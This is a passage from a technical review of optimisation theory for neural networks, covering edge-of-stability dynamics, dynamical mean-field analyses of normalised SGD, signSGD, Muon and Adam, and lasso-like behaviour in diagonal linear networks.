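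*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models the average path of the weights and ignores the individual jumps. For one unstable direction, the average path descends the loss plus $\tfrac12\sigma^2S$, where $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared size of the jumps. At each moment, $\sigma^2$ takes the value that holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$. In the notation of Damian and colleagues, $\sigma^2$ is then $2\alpha/\beta$, the value at which the jumps lower the sharpness as fast as training raises it. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and a small optimisation problem determines it at each step.

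Central flows accurately predict long stretches of training in small networks. They take too much compute to use on large networks, become less accurate as the learning rate grows, and work better for squared error than for cross-entropy. They may also fail for networks with ReLU activations.

Because a central flow sets the size of the jumps instantly, it can't describe the first moments at the edge, when the sharpness overshoots its limit and swings back. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives the size of the jumps an equation of its own. The model follows a centre $\bar w$, a direction $u$ of length 1 and a jump size $x$. The direction turns towards the largest curvature at the centre, and the other two quantities obey

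$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\tfrac12\big[\nabla L(\bar w+xu)+\nabla L(\bar w-xu)\big],\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\Big(S(\bar w)-\frac2\eta\Big)x .$$

If $x$ starts at zero, it stays there and the centre follows gradient flow. If $x$ starts positive, it grows once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, and the averaged gradient then moves the centre to flatter regions. The sharpness settles near $2/\eta$, although the equations do not impose this limit.

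A simulated step in its coarsest form takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent. Marion tested the model on four kinds of networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10. In a convolutional network with 1,000 training images, it tracked the loss about as well as the central flow did and reproduced the overshoot of the sharpness and the swings that followed.

In the model, loss spikes may occur because large jumps force the centre to turn abruptly, and a large step follows the turn badly. Using finer steps for the centre removed most of the spike and left the self-stabilisation unchanged. Raising the minimum value of $x$ also reduced the spike, because the jumps then started to grow from a higher level. Marion infers that a little noise along the sharpest direction might make large training runs more stable, but tested the idea only on a small network with 400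 training images.

Edge Flow is approximate even in simple cases. At $\eta\lambda=2.2$, it multiplies the jumps by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, per step instead of 1.2. In the example with a million weights, the growth would take 35 steps under Edge Flow instead of 38. This is much better than missing the growth entirely, but Marion gives no general bound on the error. The timing of the swings depends on the numerical step and on the minimum value of $x$. The model also covers only full-batch gradient descent.

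### When a stable oscillation exists

Self-stabilisation moves the weights to flatter regions over many steps. A separate question is whether the jumps stay bounded if the weights have nowhere flatter to go. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, treats gradient descent as a map from one set of weights to the next. When $\eta$ passes $2/\lambda$ at a minimum, the minimum loses its stability, and an oscillation with a period of two steps can take its place. For a single weight, this oscillation is stable near the threshold if

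$$3\,(L''')^2 > L''\,L'''' ,$$

where the derivatives are those of the loss at the minimum. The condition holds, for example, when the curvature falls off equally on both sides. Larger jumps then meet a flatter loss on average, which stops them from growing.

The one-example network satisfies the condition. Once one of the two signal combinations has died out, the network behaves like a single weight $v$ with loss $\tfrac12(1-v^2/2\gamma_0)^2$. For $\gamma_0=3$, the left side of the condition is 2 and the right side is about 0.22, which agrees with the steady alternation in the table. But the result is local, and the two-step oscillation itself becomes unstable if $\eta\gamma_0$ exceeds about 1.24.

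Large networks have surfaces of minima, because many sets of weights fit the same data. Gan shows that the weights can oscillate across such a surface while they drift along it towards lower sharpness. He proves that training converges from nearby starting points when the step size is exactly $2/\lambda$, although classical theory requires a smaller step. The proof assumes a single sharpest direction, a loss with four continuous derivatives and a positive version of the condition above. No one knows why trained networks should satisfy that condition. The theory also assumes that training is already at the edge of stability, so it doesn't explain the progressive sharpening that takes networks there.

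### Adding batch noise

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, combine large steps with random batches. They track the mean and covariance of the weights over many runs. Brownian approximations to SGD also include a covariance, but they usually omit a term that comes from the finite step size $\eta$. With this term, the variance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ grows when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$ and shrinks when $\lambda$ is smaller.

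For full-batch training, the sharpness and the variance along the sharpest direction have a stationary point at $S=2/\eta$, with a variance close to $2\alpha/\beta$. If the variance adjusts instantly, the equations reduce to the central flow. In the example with a million weights, they give a growth time of about 37 steps, because on a quadratic loss they give the exact threshold but only an approximate growth rate.

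Random batches lower the threshold. Let $h$ be the curvature that one batch gives along the sharpest direction. A step multiplies the squared deviation in that direction by $(1-\eta h)^2$. Averaged over batches of $B$ examples, the factor is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2\lambda^2\,\frac{\kappa}{B},$$

where $\kappa$ is the variance of the curvature across single examples, divided by $\lambda^2$. The factor reaches 1 when

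$$\lambda=\frac{2}{\eta\,(1+\kappa/B)} .$$

With $\kappa=8$, a batch of 32 lowers the limit from $2/\eta$ to $1.6/\eta$, and a batch of 8 to $1/\eta$. This fits the observation that curvature under SGD tends to stay below the full-batch limit. The formula gives the point where the average squared deviation diverges. A few extreme runs can dominate that average, so most runs may remain bounded at a higher curvature. Schmid and Murray also derive a correction for the way batch noise interacts with changes in curvature, but it made a difference of less than 1% in the network they tested.

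Two tests of the equations used a linear network with eight weights and a small classifier of handwritten zeros and ones. In the linear network, the equations predicted the average loss much better than gradient flow did when steps were large or batches small. The classifier test compared the equations with 256 runs of 200 steps, all starting from the same partly trained weights. At low and intermediate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured variance.

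With stronger noise, the predictions became worse as the distribution of runs developed heavy tails, because the equations track only the mean and covariance. The covariance matrix also becomes impractically large for big networks. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries, and the tests stopped at a few thousand weights. Discrete-time DMFT for batches that are a fixed fraction of the data avoids this matrix and doesn't assume that the predictions are Gaussian. However, its tables grow with the number of steps, and it still can't capture a direction that starts with a vanishing share of the error.

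## Optimisers that change their own learning rate

So far, the step size has followed a rule chosen in advance. Most practitioners use optimisers that compute it from the gradients during training. Adam, the standard choice for large networks, gives every weight its own learning rate, which rises when that weight's recent gradients have been small. Each step then contains a random factor that depends on the training so far, so it is not obvious that DMFT still works. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that DMFT works in the simplest case, normalised SGD, where every update has the same length and the gradient sets only its direction. Normalisation speeds up training at first, but the growing learning rate eventually makes training unstable. The discrete-time equations describe both stages.

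### Why the equations still close

The model is linear regression on random features. The inputs have $d$ independent directions, and the variance along direction $k$ is $\lambda_k = k^{-b}$. The target depends on direction $k$ with strength $k^{-a}$. Such power laws are common in real data. A fixed random matrix maps each input to $N$ features, and training changes only the $N$ weights on these features. Every step uses $B$ new examples, and $N$, $B$ and $d$ grow together with $\nu = N/d$ and $\alpha = B/d$ held constant.

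With $g_t$ as the gradient at step $t$, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_{\text{eff}}(t)\,g_t,\qquad \eta_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{\eta\sqrt d}{\|g_t\|}.$$

This is ordinary SGD with an effective learning rate that grows as the gradient shrinks. In a finite model, $\|g_t\|$ varies from run to run. But its square is a sum over $N$ features, so in the limit it settles to a fixed value, which is an equal-time correlation function that DMFT already calculates. The effective rate is therefore one more self-consistent quantity. The gradient norm at step $t$ can be calculated from the earlier steps and then used to set the rate for the update to step $t+1$. Once the rates are known, the rest of the model is linear, so there is no need to sample trajectories.

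This argument requires large batches. With one example per batch, the length of the gradient would depend on the error on that example, which stays random however large the model is.

Because the effective learning rate becomes deterministic in the limit, normalised SGD behaves there like ordinary SGD with a particular learning-rate schedule. The optimiser produces this schedule automatically, but one could also compute it before training by solving the mean-field equations.

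### How a new clock speeds up learning

When $\eta$ is very small, normalised SGD follows the same path through the weights as gradient flow, at a different speed. Let $\tau$ be time under gradient flow and $t$ time under normalised training. Where the gradient is small, gradient flow is slow and normalised training is not, so, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{dt}{d\tau} = \|g(\tau)\| .$$

To find the speed-up, we need to know how fast the gradient shrinks. Under gradient flow, the error along direction $k$ decays like $e^{-\lambda_k\tau}$. By time $\tau$ the model has learned the directions with $\lambda_k$ above about $1/\tau$, which are those up to $k\approx\tau^{1/b}$. The remaining directions contribute $\lambda_k k^{-2a} = k^{-(2a+b)}$ each to the loss, and their sum gives

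$$L \sim \tau^{-r},\qquad r = \frac{2a+b-1}{b}.$$

Each direction's contribution to the squared gradient has an extra factor $\lambda_k$. The largest remaining contributions come from directions with $\lambda_k$ near $1/\tau$, so $\|g\|^2\sim\tau^{-(r+1)}$ and $\|g\|\sim\tau^{-(r+1)/2}$. For $r<1$, integrating over $\tau$ gives

$$t\sim\tau^{(1-r)/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L\sim t^{-2r/(1-r)} .$$

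With $r=0.5$, $\tau$ grows like $t^4$, so the exponent rises from 0.5 to 2. To reduce the loss by a factor of 100, SGD must run 10,000 times as long, but normalised SGD only 10 times as long.

At $r=1$ the loss falls exponentially. For $r$ above 1, the equations predict that it reaches zero in finite time. A single weight $w$ with loss $w^2/2$ shows how this can happen. Gradient flow slows down near the minimum and never reaches it, whereas normalised flow moves at constant speed, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches zero at time 1.

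Rescaling time doesn't change the result of training. If the number of features limits the model's performance, normalised training reaches the same limit sooner.

### Why the speed-up ends

Real steps have a finite size. Suppose the single weight starts at 0.95 and each step has length 0.1. After nine steps it is at 0.05. The next step takes it to −0.05, and from then on it jumps between these two points. The gradient has size 0.05 at both points, so the effective learning rate is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is the stability limit for a curvature of 1.

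The same feedback operates in the full model. When the effective rate is below the stability limit, the error and the gradient shrink, which raises the rate. When the rate is above the limit, the gradient grows, which lowers the rate. The rate therefore settles at a constant average value, and training then resembles SGD with a constant learning rate. Lavie and colleagues find three mechanisms that can set this value.

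With fewer features than input directions ($\nu<1$), the model may be unable to represent the whole target. The part it misses acts like label noise, so the gradient of a random batch never shrinks to zero and the effective rate stops growing before training becomes unstable. For small $\eta$, the final rate is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\alpha/P}$, where $P$ measures the missing part of the target.

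In models with more features than input directions, batch noise can set the limit. Take a very wide model whose directions all have curvature 1. A step on $B$ new examples multiplies the average squared error by

$$(1-\eta_{\text{eff}})^2+\frac{\eta_{\text{eff}}^2}{\alpha},$$

where the second term is the noise from using a finite batch. This factor reaches 1 at $\eta_{\text{eff}} = 2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For a batch a tenth the size of $d$, the limit is 0.18, even though the curvature alone would allow a rate of 2. No single direction is unstable at this point, but the noise in all $d$ directions together adds as much error as the step removes. Lavie and colleagues call this state the edge of stochastic stability.

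With still larger batches, the noise becomes weak enough for the curvature to set the limit, and the rate settles at 2 divided by the largest curvature. For equal input variances and four times as many features as input directions, the conditions that Lavie and colleagues derive give these values:

| Batch ratio $\alpha$ | Final effective rate | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | Batch noise |
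| 0.2 | 0.32 | Batch noise |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | Batch noise |
| 1 | 0.80 | Batch noise |
| 2 | 0.89 | Transition |
| 4 | 0.89 | Top curvature |

The largest curvature in this example is 2.25, so the limit is 2/2.25, or about 0.89. DMFT obtains this limit from the response function, which contains the whole spectrum of curvatures, as in linear regression. The instability appears in the response to a push that changes sign at every step, as expected for weights that jump back and forth.

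In the previous section, a single unstable direction was a serious problem for DMFT because its share of the error vanished as the model grew. With power-law data, the top direction starts with a fixed share of the error, about 61% when $2a+b=2$, so the equations capture it. Simulations matched the discrete-time equations before and after the breakdown, while the continuous-time prediction failed once the learning rate reached the stability limit.

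### What larger batches and wider models gain

These regimes affect how much computation training needs, since a higher effective rate means fewer steps. In the table, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the rate by 1.79, so training needs 44% fewer steps but processes about 12% more examples in total. This is worthwhile if the examples in a batch can run in parallel. Doubling $\alpha$ from 2 to 4 doesn't change the rate, so training needs the same number of steps and processes twice as many examples.

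The batch size at which the gains stop depends on the data. If the variances fall off quickly ($b$ above 1/2), Lavie and colleagues find a critical batch size of roughly $\sqrt N$, or about 1,000 examples for a million features. Flatter spectra allow larger batches. When missing features limit the model, the rate grows only as the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch raises the total compute by about 41%.

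Widening the model can do better in that regime. For $b=3$ and $a$ above 1/2, the final rate grows roughly like $\nu^{3/2}$, so doubling the width multiplies the rate by about 2.8 while doubling the compute per step. In practice, part of the benefit comes simply from reaching the target loss, which a narrow model may never do.

### The edge of stochastic stability in trained networks

In this model the curvature is fixed and the learning rate rises until it reaches the limit. Networks with trained features can reach a similar limit when the learning rate is fixed and the curvature rises. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under SGD a quantity they call batch sharpness settles at $2/\eta$, as the sharpness does in full-batch training. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more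 weight on larger gradients.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various batch sizes and learning rates $\eta$, batch sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The sharpness of the full loss settled below $2/\eta$, and it settled lower with smaller batches.

SGD with a constant learning rate also jitters simply because every batch has a different gradient. To tell the two effects apart, Andreyev and Beneventano suddenly raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. Before batch sharpness had reached $2/\eta$, these changes only made the network jitter more, but after that point they made the loss spike.

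The two works use the same name for the edge but define it slightly differently. Lavie and colleagues place it at the learning rate where the average squared error stops shrinking, which is 1 in the very wide model with equal curvatures and $\alpha=1$. When the errors have no preferred direction, a standard random-matrix formula gives that model a batch sharpness of 2.5, so it equals 2 divided by the learning rate when that rate is only 0.8. The measurements on trained networks therefore support the general idea that the limit depends on noise, but they do not test the DMFT formula.

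### Tests on linearised networks

Lavie and colleagues tested their theory on residual networks trained to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-5M, a dataset of five million small images. They linearised each network, replacing it with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. This keeps the features fixed, as the theory requires, but the features still come from image data and a real architecture. Each run used every image once. The networks had about 1,100 to 4.1 million weights, and the batches had 2 to 10,000 images.

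The exponents $b = 1.81$ and $a = -0.32$ came from the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network before any training. They give $r = 0.095$ for SGD and a predicted 0.21 for normalised SGD. At these exponents, SGD has to train about 1,500 times as long to halve the loss, and normalised SGD about 27 times as long.

The measured loss first followed the steeper slope, then bent towards the SGD slope when the effective rate stopped growing. The full DMFT solution also matched the curves well, using only the learning rate, the kernel's spectrum, the target's strength along each direction, the number of weights and the batch size as inputs. Its memory requirements limited it to at most 3,800 steps. As predicted for these exponents, the smallest batches used computation most efficiently, and so did the narrowest networks until they ran out of capacity.

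These experiments could not test every part of the theory. The tangent kernel has infinitely many directions, so any finite network has fewer features than directions. Lavie and colleagues show that in this setting the missing part of the target always stops the rate's growth before batch noise can. The evidence for the edge of stochastic stability therefore comes from simulations of the random-feature model. The features also never changed, so the tests don't show how normalisation interacts with feature learning.

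### A separate rate for every weight

Normalised SGD adds one number per step to the theory because all weights share the same rate. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount at every step. Adam without its moving averages reduces to this rule. Such rules change the direction of the update as well as its length, and the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Unlike plain gradient descent, signSGD produces a different model if we rotate the inputs and the starting weights.

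Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, worked out the case of linear regression with a new Gaussian example at every step. The sign function jumps at zero, which rules out many standard proof techniques. But the average sign over random inputs and label noise is a smooth function of the model's error, provided that the noise has a smooth density near zero. In the limit of many inputs, the loss then follows a set of ordinary differential equations. If all inputs have variance 1 and there is no label noise, they reduce to one equation for half the mean squared error $E$:

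$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{2\sqrt2}{\pi}\,\eta\sqrt E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}.$$

For SGD the first term would be proportional to $E$. The square root appears because, as in normalised SGD, the steps do not shrink with the error. At a constant learning rate, the loss therefore stops falling at $\pi^2\eta^2/32$.

The second effect has no counterpart in normalised SGD. SignSGD divides the progress along each input by that input's standard deviation. If the inputs are independent and some have variance 1 and others 0.01, SGD learns the second group 100 times more slowly than the first, while signSGD learns it only 10 times more slowly. This advantage depends on the coordinates, because after a random rotation all inputs have nearly the same variance and dividing by the standard deviation changes almost nothing.

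Label noise can help or hurt signSGD. With Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, signSGD converged and SGD did not. Noise that is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$ hurts signSGD, because once the model's own error is much smaller than 1, the noise alone determines the sign of nearly every gradient and the model hardly improves. Averaging several examples in a batch reduces this problem. For Gaussian noise and equal input variances, signSGD learns at about 41% of the speed of SGD when both use their best learning rates.

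The equations matched simulations with 500 inputs. They also described regression on CIFAR-10 images and film reviews, which are far from Gaussian. Xiao and colleagues derived the equations with stochastic calculus and needed no memory terms, because every example is new. They conjecture that Adam rescales the inputs in the same way but responds differently to noise, and support this only with a heuristic calculation.

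For full-batch training on a fixed data set, discrete-time DMFT may already cover Adam, which updates each weight using a function of that weight's past gradients. The reduction to AMP by Celentano and colleagues allows such functions if they are smooth enough. Adam's is, as long as the small constant in its denominator stays positive, but exact signSGD would fail this condition. With Adam, the equation for a typical weight would no longer be linear, so one would have to solve it by sampling.

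### Muon and whole-matrix updates

Muon, a newer optimiser for large networks, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix. It takes a moving average of the gradient matrix and sets all its singular values to approximately 1, so the update is about equally strong in every direction it contains. Each entry of the update depends on the whole gradient matrix, so the theory needs more than a single norm or a typical weight's own history. It has to describe how the singular values and singular vectors of a noisy matrix relate to the true gradient.

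Paquette, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Phases of MUON*, do this for linear regression with an $N\times N$ weight matrix, new Gaussian examples at every step and no label noise. The matrix size and the batch grow in proportion. Using random matrix theory, they find that the squared error $q_{ij}$ along each pair of output and input directions follows

$$q_{ij}(t+1) = q_{ij}(t)-\frac{2\eta D_{ij}}{\sqrt{E(t)}}\,q_{ij}(t)+\eta^2V_{ij},$$

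where $E$ is again the loss. SignSGD obeys an equation of the same form. The two optimisers differ in $D_{ij}$, the rate of progress, and $V_{ij}$, the noise that each step adds. The factor $1/\sqrt E$ is once more an effective learning rate that rises as the loss falls.

If all directions have the same variance, Muon has no differences in variance to correct, and with well-chosen learning rates it needs the same number of steps as plain gradient descent to within a factor of about two. If the variances differ and batches are large, Muon's progress along a direction is proportional to the square root of the variance, whereas plain gradient descent's progress is proportional to the variance itself. SignSGD achieves the same improvement for independent inputs, but Muon achieves it in any coordinates.

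With small batches, Muon corrects only the directions that stand out from the noise. For steep power laws, the number of these directions is roughly the effective batch size $B(1+m)/(1-m)$, where $B$ is the batch size and $m$ is the momentum parameter. At $m=0.9$ the effective batch is 19 times the real one, so 54 examples are about enough to correct every direction in a matrix of size 1,024.

Paquette and colleagues then compare how long each optimiser needs to reach a target loss when the output variances fall off like $i^{-p}$. Muon is faster when the variances fall off steeply ($p$ above 2) and much of the target lies in the weak directions. SignSGD is faster when the spectrum is flat. In between, which one is faster can depend on the required accuracy. In one example with $p=1.5$, reducing the target loss by a factor of 100 takes about 18 times as many steps for Muon and 316 times as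 many for signSGD, so Muon is slower only if the target is easy to reach. These results are for signSGD in randomly rotated coordinates, where it gains nothing from rescaling. It would do much better in well-aligned coordinates.

The theorem behind these results covers a smoothed version of Muon over a limited training time. For the comparison, Paquette and colleagues let the smoothing go to zero and check the resulting formulas against simulations. The model has no feature learning and does not describe the edge of stability.

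Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, do include trained features, in a small attention model that learns facts such as the capital of France. They use exact average gradients and infinitely small steps, and symmetry reduces the problem to a few numbers. Under ordinary gradient flow, the model learns what a relation such as "capital" means before it learns about the individual subjects. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subjects take about twice as long. Under the continuous-time version of Muon, the model learns both at about the same speed. Under that of signSGD, the order depends on the vectors that represent the words, and some choices of vectors reverse it.

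### Adam with trained features

The infinite-width limit in *Tensor Programs IVb* covers any optimiser whose update for a weight is a function of that weight's past gradients, including Adam and a smoothed signSGD. The limit holds for finite step sizes and essentially any architecture, and all layers can learn features.

The difficulty lies in the large matrices between hidden layers. The gradient for the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer is a sum over examples,

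$$G_{ij}=\sum_\mu c_\mu\, g_{i\mu}\,\phi_{j\mu},$$

where $\phi_{j\mu}$ is the activity of neuron $j$ on example $\mu$, $g_{i\mu}$ is the gradient signal at neuron $i$, and $c_\mu$ depends on the error. Under SGD, this update changes the input to neuron $i$ through averages of $\phi_{j\mu}\phi_{j\nu}$ over $j$, where $\nu$ is a second example. These averages are entries of the feature kernel, which is why kernels were enough for DMFT.

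An adaptive optimiser applies a nonlinear function $Q$ to $G_{ij}$ first. The change in the input on example $\nu$ then involves

$$\frac1N\sum_j Q\Big(\sum_\mu c_\mu\, g_{i\mu}\,\phi_{j\mu}\Big)\phi_{j\nu}.$$

The sum over $j$ still converges to an average over a typical neuron, so a limit exists. But this average depends on the joint distribution of the neuron's activity on all the examples, so the kernels are no longer enough to compute it. This problem does not arise with a single example, because the sign of $g\phi$ is the sign of $g$ times the sign of $\phi$, but the sign of a sum over two examples does not factor this way.

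As with SGD, every useful scaling leads either to feature learning or to a lazy limit, although the lazy limit is now nonlinear. With the default scaling of common software and the largest stable learning rate, SGD approaches the lazy limit as the width grows, while Adam learns features if the constant in its denominator is negligible. *Tensor Programs IVb* suggests that this difference may have contributed to Adam's success.

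This limit is the closest existing counterpart to a DMFT for Adam with trained features. But it has the same restrictions as Yang and Hu's limit for SGD, and it provides no computationally efficient way to solve the equations for long runs.

Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, give up finite steps in order to study long times. They extend the distribution-of-neurons theory, so each neuron carries its parameters $x$, a running average $m$ of its gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient:

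$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}},\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\rho_1(G-m),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\rho_2(G^2-v).$$

Here $G$ is the gradient for that neuron, which depends on the distribution of all the others, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. If no component of $G$ ever exceeds $K$ in size, Huffman and Cohen prove that the distribution approaches the set of equilibria whenever

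$$\rho_2\le4\rho_1\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{K^2}\Big),$$

given some bounds on the trajectories, which they verify for a two-layer network with a penalty on large weights. Outside this range they construct examples that oscillate forever. Adam's common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages correspond to $\rho_2/\rho_1=0.01$, well inside the safe range. An equilibrium need not be a good solution, however, and the model has neither batch noise nor a stability limit on the step size.

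A continuous-time result for Adam may describe either of two processes, depending on how many steps its running averages of the gradient and squared gradient cover as the step size shrinks. Huffman and Cohen increase that number, so the averages still matter in the limit. If the number stays fixed, the averages cover an ever shorter stretch of training, and Adam becomes the sign flow that Li and colleagues study.

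| Work | Optimiser | Trained features | Type of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | Normalised SGD | No | DMFT, discrete time |
| Xiao and colleagues | SignSGD | No | Stochastic calculus, new data at each step |
| Paquette and colleagues | Muon, signSGD | No | Random matrix theory, new data at each step |
| Li and colleagues | Continuous-time Muon and signSGD | Yes | Exact reduction by symmetry |
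| *Tensor Programs IVb* | Adam and similar | Yes | Infinite width, discrete time |
| Huffman and Cohen | Continuous-time Adam | Yes | Distribution of neurons |

None of these theories covers Adam in a network that learns features from a limited data set over many passes. In that case, the typical weight's equation would be nonlinear, the reused data would add memory to it, and with small batches the Poisson jumps of SGD would pass through Adam's averages. Stability is also a problem because the limit on Adam's steps depends on the curvature after each weight's rescaling, and both the curvature and the rescaling change during training. Lavie and colleagues could calculate the final rate because the curvature in their model was fixed and all weights shared one rate.

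## Non-smooth penalties, losses and activations

SignSGD has a jump in its update rule, but jumps and corners can also come from the model or the task. The lasso, a standard method for finding the few inputs that matter, penalises the absolute value of each weight, which has a corner at zero. The ReLU activation has the same kind of corner, and yes-or-no labels jump between two values. DMFT works better in several of these cases than we would expect from its theorems. Discrete-time equations can include the lasso penalty directly, and a network with a smooth penalty can reach the lasso solution by gradient flow. ReLU is harder to handle because it makes the update jump during training.

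### Where the equations use derivatives

In the DMFT for random data, the drift $\Gamma$ is the average slope of $\ell$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The response functions depend on the same slope, so a corner in $\ell$ matters much less than a jump.

For the Huber loss with threshold 1, $\ell$ is the error clipped to $[-1, 1]$, so it has corners at ±1. Its slope is 1 for errors between −1 and 1, 0 for errors outside that range, and undefined at ±1. Almost no example has an error of exactly ±1, so for a linear model $\Gamma$ is the share of examples with errors between −1 and 1.

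The absolute error gives a jump, because $\ell$ is then the sign of the error. Its slope is zero wherever it exists, but the average slope is not zero. The jump has height 2 and contributes twice the density of errors at zero, about 0.80 for Gaussian errors of variance 1. Stein's lemma gives this value without differentiating anything. For a Gaussian variable $G$ with mean zero and variance $q$,

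$$\langle f'(G)\rangle = \frac{\langle G\,f(G)\rangle}{q},$$

and the right-hand side makes sense even if $f$ jumps. The averages in DMFT can therefore stay finite as long as noise spreads the predictions out. But a program that differentiates each sampled path and then averages will miss the jump's contribution.

The continuous-time proofs need more than finite averages. Celentano and colleagues require $\ell$ and its slope to be Lipschitz and allow only a quadratic penalty on the weights. For stochastic gradient flow, Nishiyama and Imaizumi allow a general penalty on each weight if its first and second derivatives are Lipschitz. The absolute value fails this condition because its gradient jumps from −1 to 1. The rounded version $\sqrt{w^2+c^2}$ satisfies it for any fixed $c>0$ and differs from $|w|$ by at most $c$. But with rounding, weights generally come close to zero without reaching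 it, and the constants in the proof grow without limit as $c$ shrinks.

### A smooth route to the lasso

One network sharpens the corner by itself as it trains. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, use DMFT to study a model with output $w\cdot x$ in which each weight is

$$w = \tfrac12(u^2-v^2).$$

The network can compute only linear functions, but because training adjusts $u$ and $v$, it follows a different path from linear regression. The loss is the squared error plus a smooth penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ for each weight, up to a common scale.

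The smallest value of this smooth penalty for a given weight $w$ is $\lambda|w|$. For example, the smallest penalty for $w=0.5$ is $0.5\lambda$, reached at $u=1$ and $v=0$. Choosing $u^2=2$ and $v^2=1$ gives the same weight but a penalty of $1.5\lambda$.

Training doesn't start at the cheapest choice. All $u$ and $v$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so every $w$ starts at zero but already has a penalty. Under gradient flow, the data make $u$ grow and $v$ shrink at the same relative rate, or the reverse, while the penalty shrinks both. The product $uv$ is therefore $\alpha^2e^{-\lambda t}$ whatever the data are. Writing $c(t)$ for this product, the penalty at time $t$ is exactly

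$$\lambda\sqrt{w^2+c(t)^2},\qquad c(t)=\alpha^2e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is the rounded absolute value again, with a corner that sharpens during training. For $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, $c$ falls from 1 to 0.05 by time 10 and to 0.0025 by time 20.

If $g$ is the gradient of the squared-error part of the loss with respect to $w$, the weight obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sqrt{w^2+c^2}\;\Big[g+\frac{\lambda w}{\sqrt{w^2+c^2}}\Big].$$

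The bracket is the gradient of the loss with the rounded penalty. The factor in front acts as a learning rate that depends on the weight's size. As $c$ goes to zero, the penalty term in the bracket approaches $\lambda$ times the sign of $w$, which jumps at zero. But the learning rate approaches $|w|$, which vanishes there, so their product is $\lambda w$.

A nonzero weight can stop moving only where $g$ equals $-\lambda$ times the weight's sign. A weight can settle at zero only if $|g|\le\lambda$, because otherwise $g$ is large enough to move it away again. These two conditions define the lasso solution.

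### Weights near the threshold

With unlimited data, each weight moves independently of the others, and $g=w-w^*$, where $w^*$ is the true weight. Once $c$ is negligible, a weight with a positive target follows the logistic equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w\,(\Delta-w),\qquad \Delta=w^*-\lambda .$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the weight ends at $\Delta$, and its remaining error eventually shrinks like $e^{-\Delta t}$. If $\Delta$ is negative, the weight shrinks to zero at the rate $|\Delta|$. For $\lambda=0.3$ this gives:

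| Target | Final weight | Eventual rate | Time to cut a small error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 461 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.01 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 23 |

The slowness comes from the learning rate $|w|$, not from the lasso itself. Under gradient flow on the lasso loss in $w$, the weights with targets 1 and 0.31 would both approach their final values at rate 1. The diagonal network avoids the jump at zero by slowing down near zero.

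If the targets have a continuous distribution around $\lambda$, some weights converge arbitrarily slowly, and the loss cannot fall exponentially. With unlimited data, a rough estimate is that the excess loss falls like $1/t^3$. At a late time $t$, the weights that have not yet converged are those with $|\Delta|$ below about $1/t$. They make up a fraction of about $1/t$ of all weights, and each adds about $1/t^2$ to the loss. The slowest weights add little to the loss because they are few and close to their final values.

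With limited data, slow weights exist even if every true weight is 0 or 1, because noise spreads out the values that the weights are drawn towards. Nishiyama and Imaizumi find that a typical weight ends at

$$w = \mathrm{ST}\big(w^*+\text{noise};\,(1+\chi)\lambda\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{ST}(x;\theta)$ is soft-thresholding, which moves $x$ towards zero by $\theta$ and sets it to zero if it is closer than that. The noise is Gaussian, and its variance is the final test error divided by $\delta$. The number $\chi$ is the response function of the weights added up over time. Soft-thresholding has slope 1 where its output is nonzero and slope 0 elsewhere, so its average slope is the share $s$ of nonzero weights. The equation for $\chi$ then reduces to

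$$1+\chi=\frac{1}{1-s/\delta}.$$

Suppose there are half as many examples as weights and 10% of the final weights are nonzero. Then $1+\chi=1.25$, so with $\lambda=0.3$ the threshold is 0.375. The mean squared test error is $(1+\chi)^2\approx1.56$ times the training error.

### Delayed generalisation

A large starting value $\alpha$ keeps the corner rounded for a long time. With $\alpha=10$, $\lambda=0.3$ and unlimited data, a weight comes within 1% of its target by time 0.05, but $c$ starts at 100 and does not fall to 1 until time 15.4. Until then, the penalty is nearly flat over the range of the weights, so it has almost no effect.

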